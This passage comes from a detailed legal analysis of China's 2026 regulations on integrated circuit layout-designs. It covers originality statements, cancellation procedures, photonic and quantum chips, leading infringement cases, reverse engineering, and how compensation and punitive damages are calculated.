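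It is less clear whether the company could claim a combination that includes the block. The rule in Article 6 covers combinations of conventional designs, and a licensed block may be unconventional and belong to somebody else. A sensible reading would let the company claim the way it arranged its own blocks around the USB interface. The new wording of Article 23 may also help. It requires a company to file only the "necessary" information, so the company might be able to leave out the inside of a block that its licence requires it to keep secret.

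Under the old rules, the company could register the whole chip without separating its own work from the design house's. It now has to find out where each area came from before it signs the statement. If it gets this wrong, the design house can ask CNIPA to cancel the registration.

The decree has no rule on layouts that software or AI tools generate. Under Article 13, the creator can be a natural person or an organisation that directs the work, has it done according to its intentions and takes responsibility for it. A company that sets the goals and limits for a placement program could therefore be the creator without naming a person who positioned each cell. It is still unclear whether the program's output would be the company's "own intellectual work". Huang lists "layout topology optimization" among the areas of competition that the rules should protect. Because companies do much of this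 work with software, Huang's list is weak evidence that using such a tool does not rule out protection.

A layout that engineers redraw from a rival's chip can be original if they take the circuit and work out their own arrangement for it. Article 37 explicitly allows people to create original layouts based on this kind of analysis of another chip. If the engineers only move a few wires, the arrangement is still the rival's.

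A tracer cannot obtain a valid registration even when the tracing was lawful, for example because the rival had never registered its layout in China. Suppose a foreign company has sold a sensor chip since 2023, and a Chinese company traces it and registers the result in 2027. The foreign company is too late to register its own layout, but it can ask CNIPA to cancel the tracer's registration because the layout is not the tracer's own work and because the application was not based on genuine creative activity. Its main evidence would probably be dated sales records and a comparison of the two chips. Cancellation would stop the tracer from using the registration against the foreign company's customers in China, but it would not give the foreign company an exclusive right.

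### Photonic and quantum chips

China IP Law Update's *China’s Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026) compares the new regulations with the 2001 text article by article. It points out that Article 3, besides gaining a paragraph under which photonic and quantum layouts "may" receive protection, drops the opening words that equated "integrated circuit" with "semiconductor integrated circuit". The definition keeps every other element, including the semiconductor base, the active component and the electronic function.

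Huang cites the arrangement of waveguides and the layout of qubits as examples of design work on the new chips. Waveguides carry light across a chip much as wires carry current, and qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer. The position and spacing of both affect how well the chip works, so the reasons for protecting ordinary layouts also apply to these designs.

It is unclear how far the new paragraph relaxes the definition above it. A chip that has lasers or light detectors alongside ordinary transistors raises no problem, because it has active components and performs an electronic function. A chip that only splits and routes light may have neither. Some quantum chips have their qubits on sapphire, an insulator, so they lack the semiconductor base.

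The paragraph could be read narrowly, to cover only chips that meet the old definition and also have a photonic or quantum function, or broadly, to let that function replace the electronic one. The purpose Huang describes supports the broad reading. Huang warns that applying the traditional definition strictly would make new kinds of chip difficult to protect, and the narrow reading would leave that problem in place.

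The word "may" is one reason for caution. Another is that Articles 27 and 30 refer examiners to the definitions in the first paragraph of Article 3 without mentioning the new paragraph. An applicant with a purely optical chip therefore has a good argument but cannot be certain of success. The applicant would be wise to point to any electronic function the chip has, such as converting the light signal into a current.

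### Asking CNIPA to cancel a registration

CNIPA can still cancel a registration on its own initiative. When someone requests cancellation, Article 30 requires CNIPA to examine the request promptly, decide it and notify both sides. The requester does not have to be a competitor or a defendant in a lawsuit, so a company could presumably hide its interest by having somebody else make the request. The draft Implementing Rules add oral hearings, provisions on filing, accepting and withdrawing a request, and a rule that the parties cannot extend the time limits CNIPA sets for them.

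The grounds for cancellation are listed in the right-hand column of the table above, and ownership is not among them. If an engineer leaves the charger company and registers its layout in the engineer's own name, the company cannot have the registration cancelled merely because it is the rightful owner. It would have to argue that the layout was not the engineer's own work or that the application involved falsification. The company would probably prefer to take over the registration rather than cancel it.

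Limited access to the file may hinder challengers more than the grounds for cancellation do. Article 50 lets the public consult the register and the paper versions of registered drawings. Nobody may consult or copy the electronic versions unless a court or another state body needs them for its work. According to Cui, most applicants file electronically. Anyone can challenge a registration, but a challenger may therefore have to do so without seeing the registered layout, or buy the chip and take it apart.

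The statement of originality could solve much of this problem, because readers could learn from it what the holder claims without seeing the full drawings. Article 50 does not mention the statement. The draft Implementing Rules specify which contents of the register the public may consult and copy. If the statement is not among them, competitors will know little more about the limits of a right than they did under the old system.

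Once CNIPA cancels a registration, Article 31 treats the exclusive right as never having existed, so any pending infringement claim has no basis. It is less clear whether a company that has already paid compensation or licence fees can recover them. Under China's Patent Law, invalidation generally does not reopen judgments and licences that the parties have already carried out, but a patent holder who acted in bad faith must compensate the losses it caused. The layout decree has no equivalent rule. A company that paid in 2029 and won cancellation in 2030 could rely on Article 31 to ask for its money back, while the former holder would ask the court to follow the Patent Law.

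The decree also has no procedure for cancelling part of a registration. Suppose the charger company's current sensor is original but its voltage detector turns out to be conventional. The layout still has an original part, so the registration should survive. Unless CNIPA could strike the detector from the statement, the company could keep threatening competitors with a claim that CNIPA had found to be unfounded.

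Those who request a cancellation, as well as holders, can now challenge CNIPA's decision in court. China IP Law Update notes that the new text also replaces the old three-month limit for filing suit with a general reference to the law. China's Administrative Litigation Law ordinarily allows six months.

### Should courts presume that a registration is valid?

A company sued for infringement will often want to attack the registration. Cui argues that it should do so only before CNIPA. In Chinese patent cases, the defendant cannot simply plead that the patent is invalid, but has to get it invalidated in a separate procedure. Cui would treat layouts the same way. The court would presume the registration valid and decide whether the defendant infringed it, while CNIPA would deal with cancellation.

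China IP Law Update attributes this view to the Ministry of Justice. It appears to come from the commentary that Cui signed, and it is not in the decree or in the answers that ministry and CNIPA officials gave to the press. Courts may find the argument persuasive, but it does not bind them.

A single procedure has two advantages. When CNIPA cancels a registration, the cancellation applies to everyone, whereas a court's finding in one lawsuit may not help the next defendant. Leaving validity to CNIPA also prevents courts from reaching opposite conclusions about whether the same registration is valid.

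CNIPA's limited checks before registration are a weaker objection to the presumption than they seem, because China also grants utility models without a full examination, and defendants still have to challenge those before CNIPA. To compensate, Chinese law lets courts ask for an official evaluation report on a utility model, and courts normally suspend the lawsuit if the defendant requests invalidation in good time. The layout decree provides for neither safeguard, so the presumption would burden the defendant more than in utility model cases.

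Under Articles 11 and 44 of the decree, copying part of a layout infringes the right only if that part is original. A court hearing such a case therefore has to decide whether the copied part was original, and cannot leave the whole question to CNIPA. It could find that the charger company's voltage detector was conventional, dismiss the claim and leave the registration in force. Cui's presumption works for deciding whether a valid right exists, but the court must still judge the part in dispute, and may occasionally disagree with CNIPA about it.

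Article 30 requires CNIPA to act promptly but sets no deadline, so a court hearing an infringement case may have to decide whether to wait for CNIPA to rule on a cancellation request. A court that goes ahead may order the defendant to stop selling a chip based on a registration that CNIPA cancels a few months later. But if courts always waited, any defendant could delay a good claim by requesting cancellation. Courts could reasonably look at the evidence behind the request and suspend the case only when cancellation seems likely.

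### Will the statement save money?

Li expects the statement of originality to reduce costs overall. Applicants would spend somewhat more on lawyers or in-house staff at the start, but the right would be more secure if somebody requested cancellation, the parties to a lawsuit would spend less on evidence and expert opinions, and buyers and licensees could see more easily what they were paying for. China IP News' *China Strengthens Protection and Utilization of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026), which printed an English version of Li's commentary, states that the original parts are "generally fixed at the registration stage".

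The argument is plausible but comes without figures. Every applicant has to write a statement, while most of the savings arise only if somebody later sues over the layout, buys it or licenses it. To take invented amounts, if a statement cost 5,000 yuan to prepare and saved 300,000 yuan in each lawsuit, applicants would spend about 57 million yuan a year at the 2025 level of 11,482 applications. It would take some 190 lawsuits a year to recover that, though sales and licences would bring savings too. Li's conclusion therefore depends on how often companies use their layout rights, for which there are no public figures.

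The savings also depend on the quality of the statements. Examiners reject only obvious failures and do not test originality, so they will do little to stop an applicant from listing every block on the chip as original. The parties to a lawsuit would then still need experts to determine which blocks deserved protection.

Competitors provide a stronger check than examiners. An applicant that lists conventional blocks makes its credibility easier for an opponent to attack, and one that lists only conventional blocks risks losing the registration. These risks should make companies more careful if they expect to enforce their rights. They will matter less to a company that registers minor layouts to qualify for tax relief. Such a company has no plans to sue, so competitors aren't harmed by its registrations and have little reason to spend money on cancelling them. CNIPA would have to remove these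 registrations on its own initiative, and the decree doesn't require it to look for them. The statement may still discourage some of these filings by making them more work.

Li's case is therefore most convincing for valuable layouts whose owners describe them carefully. A few pages written by the engineers who designed such a layout could prevent a long argument years later about what the owner meant to protect.

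### The supporting rules

The new Implementing Rules and the revised Guidelines for Examination and Enforcement do not appear to have come out in final form by early December 2026. CNIPA consulted on the supporting rules in August, and officials had promised to speed them up, but the decree apparently took effect without them. The existing guidelines have only trial status. The 2001 Implementing Rules presumably still apply where they do not conflict with the decree.

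Article 24 lists what the statement must contain, so applicants can follow it without further rules. They do not yet know whether CNIPA will require a module with an independent function, so the safest course is to include at least one among the original areas.

CCTV's summary also lists more routine parts of the draft, which cover electronic filing, the form and number of samples, fees, and the choice of a representative for joint applicants. Another provision would generally prevent applicants from changing the creator's name after filing. This supports the rule on genuine creative activity, because applicants who can change the name later have less reason to name the right creator at first.

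### Registrations from before October 2026

The decree has no transitional provision for layouts that CNIPA registered under the old rules, and CCTV's summary of the draft Implementing Rules mentions none either. These registrations have no statement of originality because the old rules did not require one. But Article 30 makes non-compliance with Article 24 a ground for cancellation and does not limit this to new registrations. Read literally, it would let anyone demand the cancellation of every older registration.

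CNIPA and the courts are unlikely to cancel a right because its holder failed to file a document that did not exist at the time. Under China's Legislation Law, new rules generally do not apply retroactively, except where lawmakers include special provisions to better protect people's rights. Such a cancellation would clearly harm the holder retroactively. The same reasoning should protect older drawings that do not meet the new standard in Article 23.

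Neither the decree nor the officials' answers confirm that anyone can use the new procedure to request the cancellation of an older registration on grounds that already existed, such as lack of originality or a late application. It would be natural to allow this, and the holder of a weak registration from 2020 could then face a challenge that previously only CNIPA could have started. The first decisions on older registrations will have to settle the question. It is also unclear whether applicants with applications still pending on 15 October must supply a statement.

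Holders cannot easily bring an old registration up to the new standard. The decree has no procedure for adding a statement later, and holders cannot file a new application for a layout that has been on sale for more than two years. In a dispute, the holder would still have to explain which parts were original.

The older registrations will remain important for years. CNIPA issued about 79,000 certificates between 2017 and 2025, and rights from applications filed just before the decree took effect can last until October 2036. If CNIPA continues to register slightly more than 10,000 layouts a year, registrations with a statement will not outnumber those without one until about 2031.

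## When is a similar chip an unlawful copy?

Chips that do the same job often look alike inside, and much of the resemblance is lawful. An infringement claim under the 2026 Regulations succeeds only if four things are true:

1. CNIPA has registered the layout, and the registration is in force.
2. The registered drawings show the part in dispute, and that part is original.
3. The defendant copied the whole layout or that part, or supplied it commercially, without the holder's permission.
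4. None of the exceptions in Articles 37, 38 and 47 applies.

Article 11 lists what only the holder may do, and under Article 44 anyone else who does any of these things must stop and pay compensation. Neither article requires that the copier knew of the registration. Copying "any" original part infringes, but the wording on selling mentions only the protected layout, chips that contain it, and products that contain such chips. A seller could therefore argue that a chip with one copied block does not contain "the layout". This argument would probably fail, because a Shanghai court has already treated the sale of such a chip as infringement.

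These rules have barely changed since 2001. They are Articles 7, 23, 24, 30 and 33 in WIPO's translation of the old text, and judgments that cite those articles are still the best guide to the new rules.

### The energy-meter case

HiTrend Technology of Shanghai, called Juquan in Chinese, designs chips that measure electricity use in single-phase meters, the kind found in most homes. It finished the layout of its ATT7021AU chip on 1 March 2008 and registered it the same year, with drawings of 16 layers. Two HiTrend employees played a part in the lawsuit that followed, according to the official summary in WIPO's *HiTrend Technology (Shanghai) Co., Ltd. V. Renergy Micro-Technologies (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd*. HiTrend hired Chen Qiang as sales manager and Zhao Cong as a chip designer in 2006, and both signed confidentiality agreements. Both later joined Renergy, a competitor in Shenzhen, where Chen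 became general manager.

Renergy released two meter chips, the RN8209 and RN8209G. In January 2010, HiTrend bought 100 of the RN8209G from a distributor, Yachuang, and had a notary record the purchase. HiTrend sued Renergy and Yachuang for RMB 15 million. Zhao told the court that he had seen the ATT7021AU layout while working at HiTrend, and that Renergy had not reverse engineered the chip.

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court commissioned an appraisal centre in Beijing to compare the chips. The centre found two matches among the features HiTrend claimed as original. One was the connection between the digital and analogue ground rails, the wires that give the two halves of the chip their zero-volt reference. Designers keep these rails apart so that switching noise from the digital half does not disturb the measurement, but the rails must connect at some point. The other match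 was a small booster circuit inside the converter, which turns the measured signal into numbers. The centre considered both arrangements original.

In December 2013 the court ordered Renergy to stop infringing and to pay RMB 3.2 million, including HiTrend's expenses. Both sides appealed, and the Shanghai High People's Court dismissed both appeals in September 2014. According to WIPO's Chinese version of the summary, the court found nothing improper in the award. WIPO's English version mistranslates this, calling the award "not appropriate".

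Renergy reported on its website that it had sold more than 10 million RN8209 chips by September 2010, so the award came to about RMB 0.32 per chip. Most invoices at the time showed prices between RMB 4.20 and 5.50. The final judgment came four years and eight months after the notarised purchase. HiTrend's ten-year right expired in 2018 at the latest, so less than half of its term was left by then.

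### A registration that survives the lawsuit

The holder needs a valid registration until the case is over. A company called Tianwei sued over the AiP1637, a chip that drives LED displays and reads a keypad. CNIPA cancelled Tianwei's registration in February 2021, while the case was still before the first court, and the court dismissed the claim. Tianwei appealed to the Supreme People's Court, arguing that it was challenging the cancellation in a separate lawsuit and that the rule allowing courts to dismiss such claims applied only to patents.

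The Supreme People's Court applied the patent approach to layouts anyway, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Clarifies IC Layout Design Rights Standing Requirements*. Waiting could have left the case unresolved for a long time, and Tianwei could sue again if it won its registration back. The court already assumed that a cancelled right counts as never having existed, which Article 31 now states. This approach is simple but hard on a holder whose registration CNIPA cancelled by mistake, because the ten-year protection term keeps running while the holder tries to restore the registration.

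A defendant can sometimes defeat an infringement claim even if CNIPA has not cancelled the layout's registration. In case no. 452 of 2025, the Supreme People's Court held that a court hearing an infringement claim may examine for itself whether the layout has a legal basis for protection. If the evidence shows that the holder applied more than two years after the first commercial exploitation, the court will not protect the layout. The ruling is item 39 in the court's annual report of April 2026, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues*. The court's summary does not name the companies or the chip.

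The charger company first sold its chip in June 2027, so if it had waited until May 2029 to apply, it would seem to be a month inside the limit. But its claim would fail if a competitor found an invoice for trial chips delivered in March 2027, and the competitor would not need to go to CNIPA first.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with Cui's argument that courts should presume a registration valid and leave challenges to CNIPA. Cui was writing about the new text, though, and the court was applying the old one, under which a defendant could only suggest a cancellation. Judges may become more reluctant to question a registration now that any defendant can request its cancellation. Still, a court can use the date on an invoice to decide whether an application was late, and it would be odd to enforce a right that the decree says CNIPA should never have registered. The ruling does not extend to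 originality, which takes technical judgment to assess.

### What the drawings protect

Under Article 34, the registered copies or drawings determine what the right covers, and the statement of originality may help to interpret what is original in the layout. China's Patent Law has almost the same rule for the appearance of products, where the pictures determine what is protected and a short written explanation may help to interpret them.

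The charger company therefore has to compare the rival's product with its own drawings rather than with its latest chip. If it moved the sensing transistors after registration, the right doesn't cover their new position unless the company registers the new version too. The right also doesn't cover features that are described in the statement but missing from the drawings. For example, if the statement describes a grounded plate on metal layer 3 but the drawing of that layer shows none, the plate isn't covered.

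The Supreme People's Court worked out much of this before Article 34 existed, in a case about a chip similar to the charger controller. In April 2012, Suzhou Saixin applied to register the layout of a lithium-battery protection chip that combines the control circuit and the switch on one piece of silicon. It later sued Shenzhen Yusheng for copying and selling the chip, and asked for RMB 1 million. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court found that Yusheng's chip was essentially the same as the original part of Saixin's layout. It awarded RMB 500,000 and made three individuals jointly liable with the company. Wininger's *The Intellectual Property Tribunal of China’s Supreme People’s Court Released Top 10* reports that the Supreme People's Court upheld the judgment in case no. 490 of 2019, the first layout infringement appeal it had accepted.

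In December 2023 the court made the judgment Guiding Case 218, with the names partly hidden. Chinese courts are expected to refer to guiding cases when they try similar cases, though they do not follow precedent as English or American courts do. Wininger translates the main points of Guiding Case 218 in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases the 39th Batch of Guiding Cases*.

According to the court, registration serves to define what is protected, not to disclose the design. Patents, by contrast, are granted only in return for publishing the invention. An accused company therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that it had no access to the registered drawings.

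The court also held that the drawings generally determine the scope of the right, but that a sample chip may supply details that are illegible in them, as long as the sample agrees with the drawings. Article 34 mentions only copies and drawings, so it is uncertain how much of this rule survives. A court could presumably still use a sample to read a blurred line. But Article 23 now requires the drawings to show the original parts clearly, and failure to do so is a ground for cancellation. A holder who needs the sample to make an original part visible therefore gives the defendant an argument for cancellation. The sample rule should still mostly apply to registrations from before October 2026, which did not have to meet Article 23.

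### Comparing two chips layer by layer

To compare the layouts, an expert takes the accused chip apart, photographs its layers and finds the area that corresponds to each part the holder claims. The expert then checks which components are on each layer, how they are arranged, and how the wires and vias connect them. In the energy-meter case, this produced a separate finding for each claimed feature, not a similarity percentage for the whole chip.

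The Shanghai High People's Court said that courts should apply a strict standard when deciding whether two layouts are identical or substantially similar, because designers have limited room for innovation. Two competent engineers working with the same circuit and manufacturing rules will often produce similar layouts, and they would be penalized for that similarity under a loose standard.

The court found that the main features of both parts corresponded one to one. Renergy pointed to a series of differences, none of which persuaded the judges:

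| Difference | The court's view |
|---|---|
| One wire takes a different course on the second metal layer | The three-dimensional arrangement of wiring and components is not substantially changed |
| Position of the connection, width of the rails, detailed arrangement, sizes and shapes | Minor |
| Transistor dimensions on several layers | Minor |
| A difference in the layer labelled ST | Caused by the companies' different manufacturing processes |

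This result is generous to the holder, even though the court called the standard strict. A layout consists of positions, sizes and shapes, and the court set aside differences in all three, leaving only the pattern of which components sit next to each other and how they connect in space.

Comparing the pattern makes sense because a copier could otherwise escape liability by making every wire 5% wider, and a copier who uses a different factory has to change many dimensions anyway. But a court that ignores too much detail could end up protecting the circuit, or the mere idea of putting one component beside another, and Article 7 excludes ideas.

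The charger chip's current sensor has four sensing transistors among 24 strips, and its wires meet at the centre line on metal layer 2. A rival chip with the same arrangement of strips, gaps and wiring would probably infringe, even if its strips were narrower and came from another foundry. A chip with 20 strips and two sensing transistors at the outer edges would not, although it measures the current on the same principle. A rival that kept the 24 strips and the four gaps but took the wires out around the edge on metal layer 3 would be harder to judge. This changes the connections much more than the single rerouted wire in Renergy's chip did, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

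### Can a small part be enough?

Renergy's two copied parts took up very little of its chip, and the court accepted that they were not central to it. The court held that this made no difference to liability, because the law protects any original part of a layout, whatever its size or function. The 2026 text keeps the wording the court relied on.

The court's other argument is stronger than the one from wording. Renergy could have used conventional layouts for both parts or designed its own, so protecting HiTrend's arrangement did not stop anyone from joining two ground rails or boosting a voltage. Copying also saved Renergy development time, a benefit the court thought was not proportional to the area copied.

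The argument against protecting small parts of a layout is that it gives their owners a lot of leverage over chip manufacturers. A chip is a single piece of silicon, so the manufacturer can't cut out the infringing 1% and sell the rest. It has to redraw that area, pay for new masks, test the result and stop selling the old version in the meantime. A company that combines blocks from several suppliers may also not know that part of its chip matches a registered layout, and it can't easily check because the electronic drawings are closed to the public.

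On the present wording, copying even a small part of a layout can be unlawful, and the main safeguard is the requirement that the part be original. A smaller part has fewer sensible arrangements, so the industry is more likely to regard the one used as standard, and two designers are more likely to arrive at it independently. Three wires and a transistor will rarely qualify as original, but a booster circuit may. A court can also award less for a small part, as the Shanghai courts did, but lower compensation does not help a company that has to take its chip off the market.

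### Who has to prove that a part is conventional?

A holder could prove completely that an arrangement is unconventional only by going through every standard layout in the industry, and the Shanghai High People's Court recognised that nobody can do this. It therefore required HiTrend to make a preliminary case that its two parts were original. Renergy could then defeat the claim with a single conventional layout that was identical or substantially similar. An earlier layout would not suffice unless it was also conventional.

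HiTrend produced its registration certificate and the appraisal report. It also produced the outcome of a cancellation procedure that Renergy had sought, in which the Patent Reexamination Board had found no defect. Renergy answered with circuit diagrams and with layouts whose features differed from HiTrend's. The diagrams did not help Renergy, because they show which components connect but not where they are.

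Guiding Case 218 follows the same division with a different emphasis. Registration alone does not establish that a layout is original, so the holder must give a reasonable explanation of why it is. If the accused company cannot produce enough evidence to rebut that explanation, the court may treat the layout as original. A "reasonable explanation" seems to require less than the file of evidence HiTrend submitted, but a holder with a valuable claim would be unwise to rely on the difference.

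The statement of originality will make this first step easier for the holder, who can present it as the explanation. Li describes it as key documentary evidence of originality. But the applicant writes it, and no examiner checks whether it is true. If courts gave it much weight, a holder could use a few well-drafted pages to force a defendant to search old chips and manuals for a counterexample. Courts would do better to treat it as a precise description of the claim and to expect supporting evidence, such as dated design files or testimony from an independent engineer.

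Defendants can use the similarity test to their advantage. The Shanghai court used "identical or substantially similar" both for comparing the accused chip with HiTrend's layout and for comparing HiTrend's layout with conventional ones. If the width of a rail is a minor detail in the first comparison, it should be one in the second too. A holder who broadens its claim to cover a rival's chip therefore makes it more likely that the claim also covers a conventional textbook layout.

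### Where reverse engineering ends

Article 37 allows anyone to copy a protected layout for personal purposes, or solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching. A university can photograph the charger controller and have students redraw its current sensor. A competitor can do the same to find out why the chip measures so accurately, even if its interest is commercial, as long as it is only analysing the layout.

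The article also allows people to create an original layout on the basis of such an analysis, and they need neither the holder's permission nor a licence. The two rules together let a competitor go a long way:

| What the competitor does | Position under the layout rules |
|---|---|
| Buys controllers, strips their layers and photographs them | Lawful |
| Redraws the complete layout to study or simulate it | Lawful if analysis is the only purpose |
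| Works out the circuit and uses it in a product | Lawful, although a patent may cover the circuit |
| Draws an original layout for that circuit and sells the chip | Lawful |
| Copies only the standard clock and control logic | Lawful, because these parts are not original |
| Copies the current sensor into an otherwise new layout | Infringement |
| Has a foundry make chips for sale from the redrawn layout | Infringement |

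The Shanghai court reasoned that chips with similar functions necessarily have similar circuits, which the layout right does not cover. The law therefore permits photographing a chip and analysing how its circuit works, but not using that work to copy the layout directly. The court explained that direct copying would greatly reduce the imitator's spending and development time, which would weaken the original company's advantage and the industry's incentive to innovate.

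The court did not strictly need to say this, because Renergy had admitted that it never reverse engineered the chip. The statement is usually treated as China's leading one on reverse engineering, but the case was about a designer who changed employers. The statement still carries weight because WIPO's collection, which the Supreme People's Court co-published, lists it among the main points of the judgment.

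A good defence lawyer would contest the sixth row of the table. Article 37 exempts an original layout created on the basis of analysis, and a layout can be original as a whole even if it contains a copied block. Read literally, the exception would cover the whole new chip, including the copied sensor. The Shanghai court rejected a version of this argument, holding that the exception was unavailable to Renergy whether or not its own layouts were original, because Renergy had copied the two parts directly in order to sell a product. This must be right in substance, because otherwise a competitor could copy the most valuable block on a chip and avoid liability by rearranging everything around it.

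The decree does not specify how a company should prove that it did not unlawfully copy a layout. The obvious precaution is to keep records of the design process. One team can analyse the chip and write a description of the circuit, and another can draw the layout from that description without seeing photographs of the chip. The decree does not require this, but a rights holder would find it hard to dismiss dated drafts showing how the layout developed.

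### Independent designers, resellers and innocent buyers

Article 37's third exception protects independent creation. If the rival's engineers arrive at the same 24 strips and the same four gaps by themselves, the rival may make and sell the chip, even if the two layouts are identical and the charger company registered first. The article does not specify who must prove independent creation, but courts will probably expect the rival to do so, because it is an exception and the rival has the design files.

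Independent creation is much harder to argue when the holder can prove that the defendant had seen the layout. HiTrend had Zhao's statement, but few holders will have such evidence. If no employee worked for both companies, the holder can show that its chip was on sale before the rival began its design, but that proves only that the rival could have examined it. Copied mistakes would be better evidence. If the charger chip contains a disconnected transistor left over from an earlier version, and the rival's chip has one in the same place, independent creation is no longer believable.

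Under Article 38, once the holder has put chips on the market or allowed someone else to do so, buyers may resell them and build them into products without further permission. For example, a distributor can resell 50,000 genuine controllers, and a manufacturer can put them in chargers and export the chargers. The article does not require the first sale to be in China, and the definition of commercial exploitation includes importing, so it appears to allow a trader to buy genuine chips cheaply abroad and import them. It does not cover a foundry that makes 10,000 more controllers than the charger company ordered and sells them on its own account, because the company never agreed to put those on the market.

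Most companies that handle copied chips buy them inside other products and never see the chips themselves. Under Article 47, a buyer does not infringe by reselling a chip or product if, when obtaining it, the buyer did not know and had no reasonable grounds to know that it contained an unlawfully copied layout. After receiving clear notice, the buyer may still sell its existing stock and anything it had already ordered, but must pay the rights holder a reasonable fee.

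If an importer has 20,000 chargers in its warehouse and another 30,000 on order when the holder's letter arrives, it can sell all 50,000 but owes a fee for them. This protection does not cover chargers it orders the following week. The decree does not define clear notice. A letter with the registration number, the chip model and a comparison of the two layouts should be enough, while a general warning about "copied chips on the market" should not.

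This exception may explain why the judgment in the energy-meter case imposed obligations only on Renergy and none on Yachuang, the distributor. The provisions that WIPO lists for the case include the old version of the innocent-buyer rule.

Foundries are in a worse position than people who obtain chips and exploit them commercially. Article 47 covers those people, but a foundry makes chips, which counts as copying. The article does not excuse a foundry that honestly believed its customer owned the layout. Foundries can ask customers for assurances and a promise to cover any claims, but such a contract does not bind the holder of the layout right.

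### The energy-meter case under the 2026 text

Renergy would have a better chance of challenging the registration today, because it could request cancellation itself and take CNIPA to court if CNIPA refused.

HiTrend would have had to be much more specific in 2008. The description it filed with its application mentioned a chip area optimised for function and performance, high resistance to interference and static electricity, and a rational arrangement of metal layers, diffusion layers and signal flow to shield sensitive signals. Any maker of meter chips might list these aims. They don't identify an original area, so under Article 24 CNIPA should ask for a correction.

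To write a proper statement, HiTrend would have had to decide in advance which areas to name. It might well have named the converter, including the booster circuit inside it. The connection between the ground rails is a less obvious choice, and HiTrend could easily have left it out, noticing its importance only after opening Renergy's chip.

The decree does not settle whether an original part is protected if the drawings show it but the statement omits it. HiTrend could argue that Article 11 protects any original part, that the drawings determine the scope, and that Article 34 provides only that the statement "may" be used for interpretation. Renergy could answer that Article 24 requires applicants to identify their original areas, which would be pointless if they could add more during a lawsuit. Li supports Renergy's position, writing that holders can no longer expand their claims at will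 in later proceedings. Courts will probably hold applicants to their lists in most cases, because that is the statement's main benefit to competitors, but the word "may" allows exceptions.

Even if HiTrend had listed the ground connection, which is a place where two sets of wires meet, it probably would not meet the independent-function condition in CNIPA's draft Implementing Rules unless HiTrend claimed it together with the circuits on either side. The booster circuit probably would meet the condition. If the final rules keep the condition and courts accept it, the ground connection, one of the two parts on which China's best-known layout judgment rests, might no longer support a claim of its own.

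## What can a copier be made to pay or give up?

A copier that loses in court has to stop and pay compensation. If the holder goes to CNIPA instead, the copier may lose its stock of chips and the masks for making them. Neither a court nor CNIPA can fine the copier for the copying itself.

### How courts calculate compensation

Under Article 46 of the 2026 Regulations, the court bases damages on the holder's actual loss or the infringer's gain. If these are hard to determine, it sets a reasonable sum based on a multiple of the layout's licence fee. If the infringement was wilful and the circumstances were serious, the court may award one to five times the resulting amount. The officials' summary of 3 August mentions only serious circumstances, but the article requires both. The infringer also pays the holder's reasonable expenses for stopping the infringement, such as lawyers' fees and the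 cost of opening the chips.

The 2001 rule, which is Article 30 in WIPO's translation, allowed only for the infringer's profit or the holder's loss, including expenses.

A holder may struggle to prove any of these amounts. To prove a loss, the charger company would have to show how many of the rival's customers would otherwise have bought its own controller. The figures for the rival's gain are in the rival's books. A licence fee helps only if someone has paid one for this layout or a comparable one, and a company that wants to keep a layout to itself will not have licensed it.

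Cui points out that the multiple of the licence fee remains compensation, not punishment, when the infringer did not act wilfully. A multiple can make sense as compensation because a licensee agrees a price beforehand, perhaps for a limited number of chips, while a copier takes the layout without accepting any limits.

The draft provided for statutory damages of up to RMB 5 million where nobody could prove the actual figures. The final text omits this, so courts will probably keep estimating damages, as they seem to have done under the 2001 text. The awards of RMB 3.2 million in the energy-meter case and RMB 500,000 in the lithium-battery case both look more like estimates than exact calculations.

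There is more guidance on punitive damages. In April 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation, which is a set of general rules that lower courts must follow. It took effect on 1 May. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Interpretation on the Application of Punitive Damages* (2026) has a full translation.

Article 10 of the interpretation partly replaces another provision cut from the draft, on the infringer's accounts. If a court orders a defendant to produce its books and the defendant refuses without good reason or supplies false ones, the court may set the base for punitive damages from the holder's claims and the available evidence. A holder who seeks only ordinary compensation can't use this rule and would have to rely on the general rules of evidence.

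### Does the interpretation cover layouts?

The preamble to the interpretation lists the statutes on copyright, trademarks, patents, unfair competition and seeds, but not the layout regulations. This is unsurprising, since the layout regulations did not provide for punitive damages in April.

The interpretation almost certainly covers layouts all the same. Its first article applies to intellectual property rights in general, and its preamble also cites the Civil Code. Article 123 of the Code lists layout-designs among intellectual property rights, and Article 1185 allows punitive damages for intentional and serious infringement of any such right. A court that refused to use the interpretation for layouts would have to invent its own tests for intent and seriousness.

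### The charger chip in figures

Suppose a rival copies the charger company's current sensor into its own controller and sells eight million chips at RMB 1 each. The court finds that the rival acted wilfully and in serious circumstances, and chooses a multiplier of three. The figures are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Amount in RMB |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's sales | 8 million × 1.00 | 8,000,000 |
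| Operating profit | 20% of sales | 1,600,000 |
| Share due to the copied sensor | 25% of the profit | 400,000 |
| Punitive damages | 3 × 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Holder's expenses | Added separately | 300,000 |
| Total payment | 1,200,000 + 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

The parties would probably argue most about the 25%. Article 46 refers to the infringer's gain from the infringement, so the rival would insist that its customers paid mainly for the rest of the chip. The decree gives no method for dividing the profit. The sensor's share of the silicon is a poor guide, because a sensor that takes up 3% of a chip may be why a charger manufacturer chose the chip. If the court attributed the whole profit to the sensor, the total would rise to RMB 5.1 million.

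The total also depends on which profit figure the court uses. Article 9 of the interpretation lets courts use operating profit as a reference, or sales profit if the defendant makes a business of infringement. The law firm CMS explains in *China Released Interpretation on the Application of Punitive Damages* that sales profit means gross profit, which is usually higher because selling and administrative expenses have not been deducted. If the rival's gross margin were 35%, the sensor's share would be RMB 700,000 and the total RMB 2.4 million. A court that cannot establish the margin may use the industry average or the holder's own margin.

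If the charger company could prove that it had lost three million sales at a profit of RMB 0.30 each, its loss would be RMB 900,000. It would then do better to claim its own loss than the rival's gain, and the wording of Article 46 doesn't give priority to either.

On the original figures, the 2001 rule would have given the charger company RMB 700,000, which is the sensor's share of the profit plus expenses. The rival would have kept RMB 900,000 of its RMB 1.6 million profit. With a multiplier of three, it would still keep RMB 100,000. The multiplier would have to exceed 3.25 before the rival lost money on the chip, not counting its own legal costs and the cost of replacing the chip.

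### Is the multiple the total?

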